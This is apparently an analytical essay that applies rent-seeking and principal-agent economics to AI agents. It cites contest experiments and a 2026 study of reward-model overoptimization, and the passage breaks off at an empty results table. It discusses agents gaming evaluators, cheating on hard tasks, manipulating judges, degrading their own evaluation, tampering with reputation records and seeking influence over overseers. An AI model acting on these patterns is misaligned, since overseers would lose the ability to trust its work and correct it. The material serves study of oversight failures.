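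When the judge responds less to influence, entry makes up a larger share of what agents spend. If r = 0.5, spending on influence can never exceed half the prize, however many agents compete. But if entering takes five hours, 100 agents enter, and they spend 495 hours on influence and 500 on entry, or 995 in total. *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs* (Cornes and Hartley, 2002) proves that, in contests where extra spending has constant or diminishing returns, total spending on entry and influence approaches the full value of the prize as the entry cost falls towards zero.

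Posner's claim therefore still holds in a broader form that counts entry costs. Some of those costs may go toward useful research planning, but in the second example 99 of the 100 entrants win nothing, and someone has to judge every proposal.

### What people spend in experiments

These predictions are hard to check against real lobbying. *Where are the Rent Seekers?* (Hillman and Ursprung, 2016) points out that governments have little incentive to publish data on the rents they create. Researchers have had to use indirect signs, such as the number of lawyers in a population or the number of golf courses and expensive restaurants in a capital city.

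Hillman and Ursprung also discuss why visible spending may be small. In one of Tullock's examples, a government wants to favour bus drivers but can't openly raise their pay, so it subsidises bus routes that few people use. The drivers compete only for the benefit they receive, which is much smaller than what taxpayers pay for the routes. Competitors together spend no more than roughly what a prize is worth to them, and the cost to everyone else can be far higher.

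In laboratory experiments, researchers can control the prize and the rules. In the earliest test of Tullock's contest, Edward Millner and Michael Pratt offered pairs of people a prize of $8. With r = 1, the prediction was that each person would spend $2. They spent an average of $2.24, so dissipation was 56 percent instead of the predicted 50 percent. With r = 3, Millner and Pratt used the formula outside its range and predicted 150 percent dissipation. They observed 84 percent. Baye and colleagues calculated that the correct prediction was between 97.5 and 100 percent, so spending fell only modestly short of the theory's prediction.

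Most later experiments found more spending than the theory predicts. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 studies of contests with r = 1 and identical players. In 28 of them, people spent significantly more than predicted. The median excess was 72 percent, and the excess in those 28 studies ranged from 10 to 256 percent. In some experiments, the average participant lost money.

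The excess grows with the number of competitors. In one study that Sheremeta describes, people spent 30 percent more than predicted in contests of two, 61 percent more in contests of four and 230 percent more in contests of nine. At those rates, competitors for 1,000 GPU-hours would spend about 650, 1,210 and 2,930 GPU-hours in total. Competitors who make enough mistakes can thus spend more than the prize on average, which perfectly rational ones would never do.

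Simple error partly explains the overspending. A confused person who picks an amount at random tends to spend too much if the budget is large and too little if it is small. Sheremeta tested this with groups of four competing for a prize of 120, where the theory predicts that each person will spend 22.5. Average spending was 29.3 when people could spend up to 60, and 21.0 when they could spend up to 40. The larger budget also made people richer, which may have encouraged spending. The only two studies in the review without significant overspending had unusually tight budgets. Chowdhury and Marini (2024), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, which reuses the same data, describe a more complicated pattern in which overspending first rises with the budget and then falls.

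Wrong guesses about rivals can't explain overspending when r = 1, because someone who expects a rival to spend more or less than the equilibrium amount does best by spending less than that amount.

People also seem to enjoy winning. Sheremeta asked participants to compete for a prize they knew was worth nothing, and told them they would have to pay for their efforts. More than 40 percent still spent something, and those who spent more also tended to spend more when the prize was real.

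We can't apply the 72 percent directly to AI agents, because a language model may make different errors and may not value winning in itself. But training could produce something that works like a taste for winning if it rewarded an agent for beating rivals regardless of how much the agent spent. A large budget also leaves more room for expensive errors.

### When one agent can influence the judge more cheaply

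Real competitors are rarely identical. Suppose there are two agents and r = 1, but one needs only a quarter of the resources its rival needs to produce the same amount of influence. Perhaps it writes more persuasively, or it comes from the same model family as the judge and can predict what the judge will like.

With two agents and unit costs c<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>2</sub>, Corchón's formula for unequal contests gives the first agent a winning chance of c<sub>2</sub>/(c<sub>1</sub> + c<sub>2</sub>). Here that is 1/(0.25 + 1), or 80 percent. Cornes and Hartley give total dissipation as

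- 2a<sub>1</sub>a<sub>2</sub>/(a<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

where a is the influence that an agent gets for each hour it spends. With a<sub>1</sub> = 4 and a<sub>2</sub> = 1, this is 8/25, or 32 percent. Each agent spends 160 hours, so total spending falls from 500 hours to 320, but the first agent's 160 hours buy four times as much influence.

Spending falls because the contest has become one-sided. The weaker agent has little to gain from trying harder, and the stronger agent doesn't need to try harder to stay ahead. Greater inequality strengthens both effects:

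| Cost of influence for agent A, relative to agent B | Agent A wins | Total spending (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 500 |
| One quarter | 80% | 320 |
| One tenth | 91% | 165 |
| One hundredth | 99% | 20 |

If agent A is the worse researcher, the last row describes almost complete capture with almost no visible waste. Suppose the award produces nothing of value whenever A wins it, and every hour spent on influence is also a loss. In the equal contest, the scheduler's community loses 500 hours to influence and an average of 500 to bad awards. When A's influence costs a quarter as much, the losses are 320 and 800. At a hundredth of the cost, they are 20 and 990. The total hardly changes, but nearly all of it now comes from bad awards, which someone who measures only spending would miss.

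Agents that can easily influence their overseers don't always do bad research. Corchón notes that competitors with lower costs, or with more to gain from the prize, are more likely to win, so a contest can sometimes favour the party that would use the prize best. If agents that understand their subject also find it easier to write convincing proposals, the 80 percent may be mostly good decisions. The formula can't distinguish these cases, so someone has to compare the winners with an independent measure of research quality.

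A biased judge produces the same numbers. Suppose influence takes the same effort for both agents, but the judge favours A so strongly that A would win 80 percent of the time if both spent equally. In Corchón's model, both then spend 160 hours and A wins 80 percent of the time, so equal spending is not evidence of a fair contest.

The stronger agent also gains from keeping the contest going. If A needs a quarter as many hours as its rival to get the same influence, it expects to win 800 hours and spend 160, for a gain of 640. A coin toss would give it 500. For two agents with r = 1, the stronger one prefers the contest to a coin toss once its rival needs about 2.4 times as many hours for the same influence. An agent with that advantage would have a reason to resist replacing the judge with a lottery.

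Adding another skilled influencer brings the spending back up. Suppose a second agent arrives that, like the first, can influence the judge as much as B can in a quarter of the time. Under Corchón's condition for who takes part, B now does best to spend nothing, because every hour it spent would return less than an hour in expected winnings. The two skilled agents compete as equals and spend 500 hours between them. An agent that spends nothing has no chance of winning in Tullock's formula, so B drops out, even though it may be the best researcher of the three. Cornes and Hartley show that, in general, when there are many competitors of each kind, the most skilled influencers drive out the rest or account for nearly all the spending, and inequality no longer reduces the total.

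### When influence becomes cheaper for everyone

One might expect waste to fall as language models make persuasive writing cheaper. In Tullock's contest it does not. If each unit of influence costs c, each agent produces

- r(n − 1)V/(n<sup>2</sup>c)

units, so halving the cost doubles the amount. Total spending is the number of units times c, and c cancels out. If the cost of a polished draft falls by 99 percent for everyone, two agents in the raffle contest will produce 100 times as many drafts and still spend 500 hours. The search contest works the same way, because competitors respond to cheaper draws by taking more of them.

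The result holds only if costs fall equally for all agents and nothing limits the volume of drafts. If only one agent gets the better writing tool, the contest becomes unequal and total spending falls, but the award becomes easier to capture. The calculation also leaves out the overseer's workload. A judge that reads every draft now has 100 times as much to read, even though the agents' spending has not changed.

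Influence may instead get harder to produce as an agent does more of it. After the easy improvements, each further gain in the judge's score may take many more attempts. Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, give the result for a contest in which an amount of influence x costs x<sup>γ</sup> and an agent's chance of winning is its share of all the influence. Dissipation is then

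- (1/γ)(n − 1)/n

With γ = 2, twice as much influence takes four times as many hours. Two agents competing for a prize worth 1,000 hours spend 250 hours in total, ten spend 450, and the total never exceeds 500 however many compete. Setting r to 1/γ in the original formula gives the same results, so an estimate of r based on what agents spend already includes the effect of γ, and reducing the result again would count that effect twice.

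Frankel and Kartik compare this with a signalling tournament, where making influence harder does not reduce waste. Each agent privately knows its own ability, and better agents can produce impressive work with less effort. The judge infers each agent's ability from its work and gives the prize to the best. In the simplest version, the agents together waste (n − 1)/n of the prize, just as in Tullock's contest with r = 1. Making the work harder in the same way for everyone does not change this share, because agents adjust how much they do. The share approaches 100 percent as the number of competitors grows.

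The signalling tournament is the reverse of the captured contest. The best agent always wins, but the agents may waste nearly the full value of the prize proving which of them is best. To choose between the models, a developer has to find out whether better researchers can write impressive proposals more easily. If a language model can write an equally impressive proposal for a bad idea, proposals no longer show who the better researchers are, and the agents are only competing for influence.

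### When several rounds decide the award

Some awards depend on more than one judgement. A scheduler might have the judge compare two agents' proposals repeatedly and give the 1,000 GPU-hours to the first agent to win twice. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies how such rules affect how much two equal rivals spend in total.

In the best-of-three example with r = 1, the calculation starts from the last round. If each agent has won once, the last round is an ordinary contest for the full prize, and they spend 500 hours in total. In the second round, the winner of the first can take the whole prize, while the loser can only force a third round, where its expected gain is 250 hours. The leader therefore spends more than its rival. Together they spend about 188 hours in the second round, and the leader wins it three times out of four. In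 the first round, they spend about 328 hours. Since the third round takes place only a quarter of the time, total spending averages about 641 hours, compared with 500 for a single round.

Economists call the loser's loss of motivation the discouragement effect, and it keeps total spending below the value of the prize. Deng and colleagues prove an upper limit for any contest of this kind that can end after finitely many rounds:

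- total spending < (1 − φ<sup>L</sup>)V

Here φ is the share of the prize that each of two equal rivals keeps as profit in a single round, and L is the smallest number of rounds in which someone can win. With r = 1, φ is one quarter. A best-of-three contest can end after two rounds, so its limit is 1 − (1/4)², or about 94 percent of the prize. This is far above the 641 hours in the example, so the limit is more useful for ruling out that rivals spend the whole prize than for estimating how much they will spend.

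As contests get longer, this limit approaches 100 percent, but actual spending need not. Deng and colleagues show that in a best-of-K contest, spending stays below the prize by a fixed margin, no matter how large K is. The same holds for a tug-of-war, where an agent wins by getting a set number of rounds ahead. In both contests, only the number of wins matters, not their order, so an early lead keeps its value and eventually discourages the agent that is behind.

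Rules that make leads fragile increase total spending. If an agent must win K rounds in a row, one loss wipes out its progress, so its rival always has a reason to keep trying. Total spending approaches the full prize as K grows. The same can happen in a tug-of-war that occasionally returns to the start at random, if winning requires a large enough lead. Deng and colleagues prove that spending gets close to the full prize only if the lead is almost certain to change hands before the contest ends. A scheduler that regularly erased agents' records to give those behind another chance could therefore increase spending on influence, if the award still required a long lead.

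## How to tell when influence pays better than the task, and what capability does to the answer

In contest models, the quality of the work is fixed, and agents choose how much to spend on influence. But an agent can also raise its reward by doing better work, so when it spends an hour on influence, it gives up whatever it would have earned in that hour on the task.

### A model with two activities

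Suppose an agent has B hours to divide between its task and influence. If it spends e hours on the task, that work earns it a√e, and each hour of influence earns it b, after allowing for any expected penalty. Its total reward is

- a√e + b(B − e)

The square root gives the task diminishing returns. With a = 10, the first hour earns 10, and the next three together earn another 10. By the 25th hour, an extra hour earns only about 1. If b = 1, influence pays better from then on. In general, the agent does best to stop working on the task at

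- e = (a/2b)²

An agent with 20 hours therefore spends them all on the task. An agent with 100 hours spends 25 on the task and 75 on influence, for a total reward of 125, compared with 100 if it had worked only on the task.

| Agent with 100 hours | a | b | Hours on the task | Hours on influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 1 | 25 | 75 |
| Twice as good at the task | 20 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
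| Twice as good at influence | 10 | 2 | 6 | 94 |
| Twice as good at both | 20 | 2 | 25 | 75 |
| Nearly impossible task | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 99.75 |

An agent that becomes twice as good at both the task and influence divides its time exactly as before. Greater skill changes the split only if one skill grows faster than the other. A larger time budget also changes it, because the first 25 hours still go to the task and the rest goes to influence. If the budget grows from 100 hours to 1,000 and both skills stay the same, influence rises from 75 percent of the agent's time to 97.5 percent. The effect of greater capability in this model therefore depends on whether the agent gains a larger budget, more skill at the task or more skill at influence.

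The last row of the table implies that influence should concentrate on tasks the agent can hardly do. An agent that works honestly on easy tasks may have the same skills and motives as one that cheats on hard ones. Developers can test this prediction by comparing cheating rates on solvable and unsolvable versions of the same task. A falling cheating rate on a fixed set of tasks may also mislead them. A better model finds fewer of those tasks nearly impossible, so it should cheat less on them, but people will then give it harder work.

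A developer can test the scheduler with 1,000 GPU-hours to award without knowing a or b. The developer takes a finished proposal and makes two copies, one with ten more hours of pilot experiments and one with ten more hours of rewording. If the judge raises its score more for the rewording, an agent would gain more from influence than from research at that point. The developer should repeat the test at several budgets, because the first hours of research are usually the most valuable.

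### How far the threshold depends on the assumptions

The 25-hour threshold depends heavily on the square root. If the task instead earned 10 times e to the power 0.8, its returns would diminish more slowly and the threshold would be 32,768 hours. Two agents that look equally good on short tasks could therefore turn to influence at very different budgets.

Influence may have diminishing returns too. If m hours of influence earn b√m, there is no threshold. With a = 10 and b = 1, the agent puts about 1 percent of its time into influence whether it has ten hours or ten thousand. The prediction that richer agents shift towards influence therefore holds only if returns diminish more slowly for influence than for the task.

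Some kinds of influence, such as finding a security flaw in a scoring program, take many hours of work before they earn anything. Suppose influence earns nothing for the first 50 hours and 1 unit of reward an hour after that. An agent with 145 hours does best to spend them all on the task. With 146 hours, it does best to spend 25 on the task and 121 on influence. Its total reward barely changes, but the part it earns from the task falls from about 120 to 50. As the agent's hours increased, an overseer with a trustworthy measure of quality would see the work improve steadily, then suddenly get much worse.

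### Tasks that are hard to measure

The value of *a* can be low because the task is difficult or because the evaluator can't recognise good work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies the second case, using the example of a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Teachers could also cheat, and in 1989 a South Carolina teacher was caught giving students the answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

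In the model, an agent divides its effort among several activities, and the burden of that effort depends only on the total. The principal sees noisy signals of some activities and pays a wage that rises with them. Paying more for one activity then draws effort away from the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the harder it is to measure the other activities, the weaker the incentive for the measured one should be. The best contract can be a fixed wage even when some of the work can be measured well.

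A fixed wage works only if people do some good work without a bonus. Wang and Huang similarly assume that an AI agent already cares to some degree about the principal's real aims. In their formula, if the evaluator's weight r falls to zero, the agent gives each quality the weight (1 − λ)w, in proportion to its true importance. The distortion disappears only because of that assumption, since a model that worked only for reward would have no reason to do the task once r was zero.

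Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that a principal can also encourage a task by making the alternatives less attractive. Their model implies that employers should restrict outside activities most where the main job is hardest to measure. A salesperson on commission can have more freedom to run personal errands than an official on a fixed salary, because the commission already gives the salesperson a reason to work. In the two-activity model, halving b has the same effect on the threshold as doubling a. Restricting access to a scoring script may therefore increase an agent's effort on the task as much as a large improvement in its skill would, and it is often easier.

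They also recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, with strong incentives only in the first. A developer could likewise train one agent intensively on code with reliable tests and use much weaker rewards for another that writes research plans.

### Where the most able go

Economists have similarly asked what makes talented people choose careers in rent-seeking. *Entrepreneurship* (Baumol, 1990) argued that every society has ambitious and inventive people, and that the rules about what pays largely determine whether they produce anything useful. In ancient Rome, a man of rank could respectably grow rich from land, moneylending or public office, but trade and industry carried a stigma. Cicero, an honest governor, ended his term in Cilicia with 2.2 million sesterces, more than three times what he considered a luxurious annual income. In imperial China, the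 best rewards went to people who passed examinations in subjects such as philosophy and calligraphy, and officials then recovered the cost of their studies from the people they governed.

The rules could also change. Early medieval barons got rich by seizing each other's land, and their inventions included better castles and armour. By the end of the eleventh century, towns had gained protection from arbitrary taxes, the church was trying to limit private wars, and water mills were common in France and southern England. Even then, one mill owner won a court ban on nearby mills driven by animals or people. Baumol relied on historians' work and did not regard these examples as proof. They illustrate how a society could have plenty of inventive people and still get little from them, depending on how those people used their ability.

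Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1991) modeled this idea in *The Allocation of Talent*. People can be workers, entrepreneurs or rent-seekers, and rent-seekers take a share of entrepreneurs' profits. Able people gain most where they can apply their advantage on a large scale. If businesses can expand more easily than rent-seeking can, the most able people start businesses, and rent-seeking lowers income but does not slow growth. If rent-seeking can expand more easily, the most able people become rent-seekers, and growth slows because less able people are left to improve technology.

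In this model, more people become rent-seekers when rent-seeking takes a larger share of profits, but the most able person's choice depends only on how easily each activity can expand. Murphy and colleagues also found that countries with more engineering students grew faster, while those with more law students grew slower. This is weak support for the model, because countries differ in many other ways and lawyers also do useful work.

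For AI agents, the counterpart of a large operation is a reusable method. A phrase that raises one model judge's score will probably work on every copy of that judge, so an agent that finds one can use it on thousands of proposals. If each research problem needs fresh work, the most able agents have more to gain from influence. But good software is reusable too, so neither activity automatically has an advantage.

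In a different model, the least able manipulate most. In *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026), contestants divide their effort between creative work, which yields more for those with greater expertise, and mechanical work, which anyone can do and which AI makes more productive. Competition leads the less able to do too much mechanical work, while the most able have better uses for their time. When AI makes mechanical work productive enough, everyone relies on it, and results no longer show who has expertise.

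Qiu and colleagues checked part of this with nearly 1,500 scripts from machine learning competitions held before ChatGPT. Stronger contestants did roughly 50 percent more creative work than weaker ones and about the same amount of mechanical work. The contestants didn't have today's AI tools, so the data can't show what happens when those tools become very powerful. Mechanical work, such as tuning a program's settings, is also milder than deceiving a judge. The comparison with Murphy and colleagues still shows what to measure, namely how much an agent's skill at influence depends on its general ability. The strongest agents are the most worrying if general ability makes an agent much better at influence, but the weakest have the most reason to use influence if it is easy for any agent.

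### What Wang and Huang prove

Wang and Huang try to show that AI agents will always neglect whatever their evaluators fail to measure, and that the problem gets worse as agents gain tools. They start from five axioms:

1. The quality of work has at least two dimensions.
2. The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than the work has.
3. The agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a limited amount of effort.
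5. When an agent can combine tools, a fixed share of the possible pairs adds a new quality to check, such as whether it passed the right output from one tool to the next.

They describe all five as undeniable. The proof also needs their formula for the agent's weights, which gives a quality extra weight if the evaluator measures it. The main result follows from that formula and diminishing returns. Every unmeasured quality has the lowest weight relative to its true importance, so the agent gives it less effort than the principal would want.

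The proof shows that a distortion always exists, but its size depends on λ, the evaluator's share of influence over the agent's behaviour. In the earlier example of two equally important qualities, only one of them measured, the principal loses 0.14 percent of the best possible value if λ is 0.1, 5 percent if λ is 0.5, and 23 percent if λ is 0.9. Because the loss may be too small to matter, a developer still has to estimate λ, for example by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation.

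Wang and Huang also propose an index for predicting where an agent will put its effort, which divides the agent's weight on a quality by that quality's true importance. They claim that the agent does too much of anything with an index above 1. The claim fails when the evaluator overrates one quality slightly and another greatly. Suppose three qualities matter equally, λ is one half, and the evaluator gives them weights of 10, 1.1 and 0. The second has an index of 1.05, but the agent gives it only 3.5 percent of its effort instead of a third, because the first takes nearly all of it. Developers can use the index to compare qualities, but an index above 1 doesn't always mean that the agent does too much of something.

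If every pair of tools interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities to check, 20 create 210, and 100 create 5,050. A developer who can check five qualities per tool covers 91 percent of them with 10 tools, 48 percent with 20, and 10 percent with 100. Coverage approaches zero as the number of tools grows, unless spending on evaluation grows roughly as fast as the number of pairs.

This depends on a fixed share of pairs interacting. If each tool interacts with at most ten others, however many tools there are, the number of qualities grows in proportion to the number of tools, and the evaluation budget can grow at the same rate. Many interactions may also matter too little to be worth checking.

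Wang and Huang's formula doesn't support their conclusion that the distortion must grow as coverage falls. If the evaluator measures nothing, all the weights are proportional to true importance, so the distortion is zero. The table shows what happens at partial coverage when λ is one half, all qualities matter equally and returns follow a square root. In the first column of losses, the evaluator gives each measured quality a weight of 1. In the second, it divides a fixed total weight among the measured qualities.

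| Share of qualities measured | Value lost, fixed weight on each | Value lost, fixed total weight |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 0% |
| Half | 5% | 11% |
| One in 10 | 3.5% | 45% |
| One in 100 | 0.5% | 80% |

The warning about tools is therefore right if the same amount of reward depends on fewer and fewer measured qualities. That is plausible for an agent whose whole training score comes from a few tests, but it is an extra assumption.

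A single score for an agent's entire work can respond to every quality of that work, though Wang and Huang object that one number measures only one dimension. If the score gave each quality its true weight, an agent that maximised it would have no reason to neglect any of them. Real scores never get all the weights right, and the wrong weights will cause some distortion. You can't tell how wrong the weights are by counting the evaluator's outputs.

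### The conjectured turn against the evaluator

The results so far assume a fixed evaluation, so they concern gaming. Wang and Huang also conjecture that an agent above some level of capability, measured by its budget B, will spend part of that budget on making its work harder to evaluate. At low budgets, productive effort is so valuable that the agent has no reason to divert any of the budget from it. As the budget grows, the agent gains less from further productive effort, until it gains more by making evaluation harder. They call gaming a fixed evaluation the "Goodhart regime" and degrading the evaluation the "Campbell regime", after two scholars who studied how measures fail.

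The argument has the same structure as the two-activity model, so it needs the same assumption about returns. If the first small effort to confuse the evaluator is extremely productive, the agent gains by making some such effort at every budget, and there is no threshold. Wang and Huang acknowledge that their proof is incomplete.

The conjecture also has a more basic gap. In their formula, an agent earns reward for the qualities that the evaluator measures. Making one of them unmeasurable removes that reward and gives the agent nothing in return, so an agent with these weights would never spend resources on it. For the conjecture to hold, the evaluator has to make up for the lost reward, such as by giving full marks for whatever it can't check or by putting more weight on what it still can. The incentive therefore exists when a judge gives confusing proposals the benefit of the doubt, but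 not when it rejects whatever it can't verify.

They also assume that evaluation covers less as agents become more capable, because the agents' work becomes more complicated. This is often reasonable, but a capable agent can also produce work that is easier to check, and for some tasks formal verification may cover every quality that matters.

A second conjecture describes a "capability trap", a range of capability in which a more capable agent leaves the principal worse off. In the example with a 50-hour initial investment, one extra hour in the budget led the agent to abandon most of its task work. This shows that a capability trap can occur, but not that such traps are common.

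### Do rents grow with ability?

The broadest version of this question is whether highly capable AI systems will gain power over the people they work for. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects this for two reasons. The first is that trial and error works best for goals that people can measure quickly. An AI system can test many ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't use the same method to help Bob work out whether he should vote for her, because no quick measurement shows whether it succeeded. In the two-activity model, b would grow faster than a.

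His other reason is that training selects for whatever performs well. A system that seeks influence has good reason to perform well, because doing so gets it more influence, so training may not distinguish it from a system that simply aims to do the task. Christiano says he doesn't know how often such systems would arise. Training changes models gradually, so a model may already have roughly the right goals before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to help. But he finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He also thinks people could suppress it only while they understood the situation better than the systems did, and that automated overseers would come under the same pressure.

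Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that economists have studied agents for decades without finding that smarter ones cause more trouble, other things being equal. Most of their models already assume perfectly rational agents, and the agency rents are usually modest. He gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch choosing people to run a kingdom, and argues it is far from obvious that the child would do worse with abler advisers. Hanson expects rents to grow roughly in line with the value of the work, so that people and AI systems both gain.

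Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, objects that human agents behave well largely because institutions or rivals would stop them if they didn't. Some fraudulent investors escape punishment. If nobody could detect or punish abuse by AI agents, most of the economic literature would no longer apply.

Carlier and Davidson (2020) found in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* that the two sides were partly arguing about different things. They asked Christiano whether his scenario required unusually large rents. He said no, because ordinary rents could make AI systems collectively rich, and people might then lose a conflict with them or have a smaller share of influence over the future. He compared this to the rise of China, which can make Americans richer and still worry them. Agency theory covers how large a rent an agent can get,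 but not what the agent does with it later.

Ordinary rents could build up over time. Suppose two agents each start with 30 hours, a = 10 and b = 1, and each week's reward becomes the next week's budget. The first works only on its task. The second spends 25 hours a week on the task and the rest on influence. After one week, they have almost the same budget, 54.8 and 55 hours. After five weeks, they have 96 and 155. The first agent never gets past 100 because the task has diminishing returns, while the second gains 25 hours every week for as long as the overseer keeps granting them. No single week's advantage looks alarming. The build-up happens only if agents can keep what they earn, and Carlier and Davidson note that some AI systems are switched off after each run. A developer could also prevent it by setting each week's budget afresh.

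Carlier and Davidson conclude that the literature is consistent with AI agents getting some rents but doesn't predict how much. In some standard models the agent gets none, because the principal can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Complicated tasks and poor monitoring tend to increase rents. Competition reduces them, and it may be stronger among AI systems than among people because AI systems are easy to copy.

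They also list assumptions that may not hold for AI:

- **The principal knows what the agent could do.** The economist Daniel Garrett told them that it is easy to write a model in which a principal unknowingly rewards a disastrous action. Economists rarely do so because the result is so obvious, and their silence is not evidence that it can't happen.
- **The principal is at least as capable as the agent.** Despite an extensive search, they found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning was more limited than the agent's.
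- **Someone can enforce contracts.** Carlier and Davidson partly defend this one against Armstrong, since people who couldn't hold AI agents to an agreement would soon stop using them. That defence requires people to notice the problem, and an overseer whom the agent has misled may not.

The results also depend heavily on each model's details, so modest rents in the models economists have studied are weak evidence about very different agents.

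Hanson's strongest point still holds despite these objections. Greater ability alone doesn't make an agent worse for its principal, just as doubling both skills left the threshold at 25 hours. But he also lists conditions that do make agency harder, including hidden actions, agents with few substitutes, and agents that can coordinate easily. As AI becomes more capable, long tasks that nobody can follow and copies of a single model could worsen all of these. Christiano still has to show that they will worsen faster than oversight improves. There is little theory on this question. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* models a race between oversight and AI that includes both of Christiano's mechanisms, and reports finding no earlier quantitative treatment of that race.

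Historical examples support both sides. Commenting on Carlier and Davidson's essay, Ben Garfinkel observed that societies have increasingly relied on imperfect measures since the industrial revolution, and have pursued them harder, while life has mostly got better. Carlier and Davidson suggest also looking at military security, since guards have sometimes killed the rulers they were protecting.

### Whether trade pays better than capture

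Another reason for optimism is that a capable agent might do better by trading with people than by capturing its overseers. An agent that could own property and sell its services could buy the computing time it wanted. Manipulation would put those earnings at risk, because customers would leave if they found out. This would work even if the agent didn't share human values, as long as it found honest business more profitable.

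Suppose we add trade to the two-activity model, and t hours of selling services earn the agent 20√t. With a = 10 and b = 1, the agent turns to influence only after spending 125 hours on the task and trade, compared with 25 hours on the task alone when it can't trade. But if it becomes twice as good at influence, the 125-hour threshold falls to about 31 hours. Trade protects the overseer most when the agent's useful skills improve along with its skill at influence, and when plenty of profitable work remains.

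Critics reply that an agent can trade and cheat at the same time. It will cheat wherever the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty, and a more capable agent may be harder to catch. If people eventually have little to sell that AI systems can't produce for themselves, the systems will also lose less by breaking an agreement. An agent that could do serious damage might even use that threat to get better terms, which would make the trade partly extortion.

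Trade also depends on institutions that barely exist for AI agents. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that an agent with legal personhood would need assets under its own name that a court could seize. Reputation requires reliable records of past behaviour, and agents might be able to erase or falsify them. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by the economist Harry Pei in which participants can manipulate their records. In that model, cooperation always breaks down among participants who stay in the market for a very long time, but can sometimes survive among those who stay for a moderate time. An agent that wanted to profit from both trade and capture would have good reason to tamper with its records first.

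## How to measure rent in a trained model

In the two-activity model, an agent's skill at influence is a known number. With a real language model, a developer has to measure how much of the reward comes from better work. They can score the same answers with both the reward model used for training and a more trusted measure, then compare how much each score rises during training.

### Where the method comes from

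Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found an affordable way to do this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model as the gold measure in place of human ratings, because a careful study would need a great many ratings. The large model labelled pairs of answers, and smaller proxy reward models learned from those labels. The researchers then optimized a language model's answers for high proxy scores in two ways, using reinforcement learning, which changes the model's parameters, and best-of-n selection, which does not. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

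With both methods, gold reward first rose and then fell while proxy reward kept rising. These formulas fitted the results:

- gold gain from best-of-n selection = d(α − βd)
- gold gain from reinforcement learning = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the answers have moved from those of the starting model. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold gain from best-of-n selection peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and falls back to zero at d = 5.

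### How the 2026 study worked

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues combined this method with the economics of regulation. They treated the language model as a firm, the proxy reward model as its regulator, and gold reward as social welfare. They built both language models and reward models from each of three small open models: Qwen (1.7 billion parameters), Llama (about 1 billion), and OLMo (about 1 billion).

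All the reward models learned from the same pool of comparisons, and the three families had written equal shares of the answers in it, so a Qwen reward model had seen no more of Qwen's answers than a Llama reward model had. But the Qwen reward models learned faster. After 20,000 comparisons, they picked the better answer 87 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for Llama and 79 percent for OLMo. To compare reward models of equal accuracy, the researchers also trained Qwen reward models on only 3,000 comparisons, which lowered their accuracy to the others' level.

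Gold reward was the average score from two larger, 8-billion-parameter reward models, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama. These two models also labelled the comparisons used to train the proxies.

For best-of-n selection, each language model wrote 256 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the researchers tested all nine combinations of language model and reward model. Reinforcement learning took much more computing, so they limited it to the four combinations that used only Qwen and Llama, and ran each three times for 600 steps. Every ten steps, the language model answered the same 500 prompts, and all the reward models scored the answers.

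### Rent and the capture index

Raw scores from two reward models have different scales. Wang and colleagues put them on a common one by scoring a reference set of answers from the three starting models. For each reward model, they subtracted its average score on that set and divided by the standard deviation. A normalised score of 1 then means one standard deviation better than the average reference answer. Their two main measures are

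- rent = normalised proxy reward − normalised gold reward
- capture index = 1 − (gain in gold reward ÷ gain in proxy reward)

Suppose training raises proxy reward by 2.0 and gold reward by 1.2. Rent has grown by 0.8, and the capture index is 1 − 1.2/2.0 = 0.4, so 40 percent of the proxy gain is rent. The results were similar when the Qwen language model trained against the Qwen reward model. Gold reward rose from about 0.5 to 1.67, and the capture index was 0.41, which implies a proxy gain of about 2.

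The index is 0 if gold reward rises as much as proxy reward, 1 if gold reward doesn't change, above 1 if it falls, and negative if it rises more than proxy reward. Because the index is a share of the proxy gain, it doesn't measure the amount of rent. With a proxy gain of 0.5, an index of 0.6 means 0.3 of rent. The index is also unreliable when the proxy gain is small. If proxy reward has risen by 0.1 and gold reward by 0.05, an error of 0.05 in the gold gain could move the index anywhere from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues therefore calculated it only for proxy gains of at least 0.25.

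The index averages over all of training, so it can understate how much of the latest proxy gain is rent. Suppose gold reward had already gained its full 1.2 when the proxy gain was 1.5. The index would then be 0.2. It would rise to only 0.4 as the proxy gain reached 2.0, even though all of that last 0.5 would be rent. In one Qwen run, the index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. A developer deciding whether to stop training should also calculate the index over recent steps.

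Despite its name, the capture index measures the gaming of a fixed evaluator, so a high index does not mean that an overseer has come to serve the agent. A low index doesn't rule that out either, because an agent that misled the proxy and the gold evaluator equally well would have an index near 0.

### How much of the gain was rent

By the end of reinforcement learning, 41 to 66 percent of the proxy gain was rent. Answers, which started at about 220 tokens (word fragments), had also grown longer.

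| Language model | Reward model | Capture index | Final answer length (tokens) | Correct answers to factual questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
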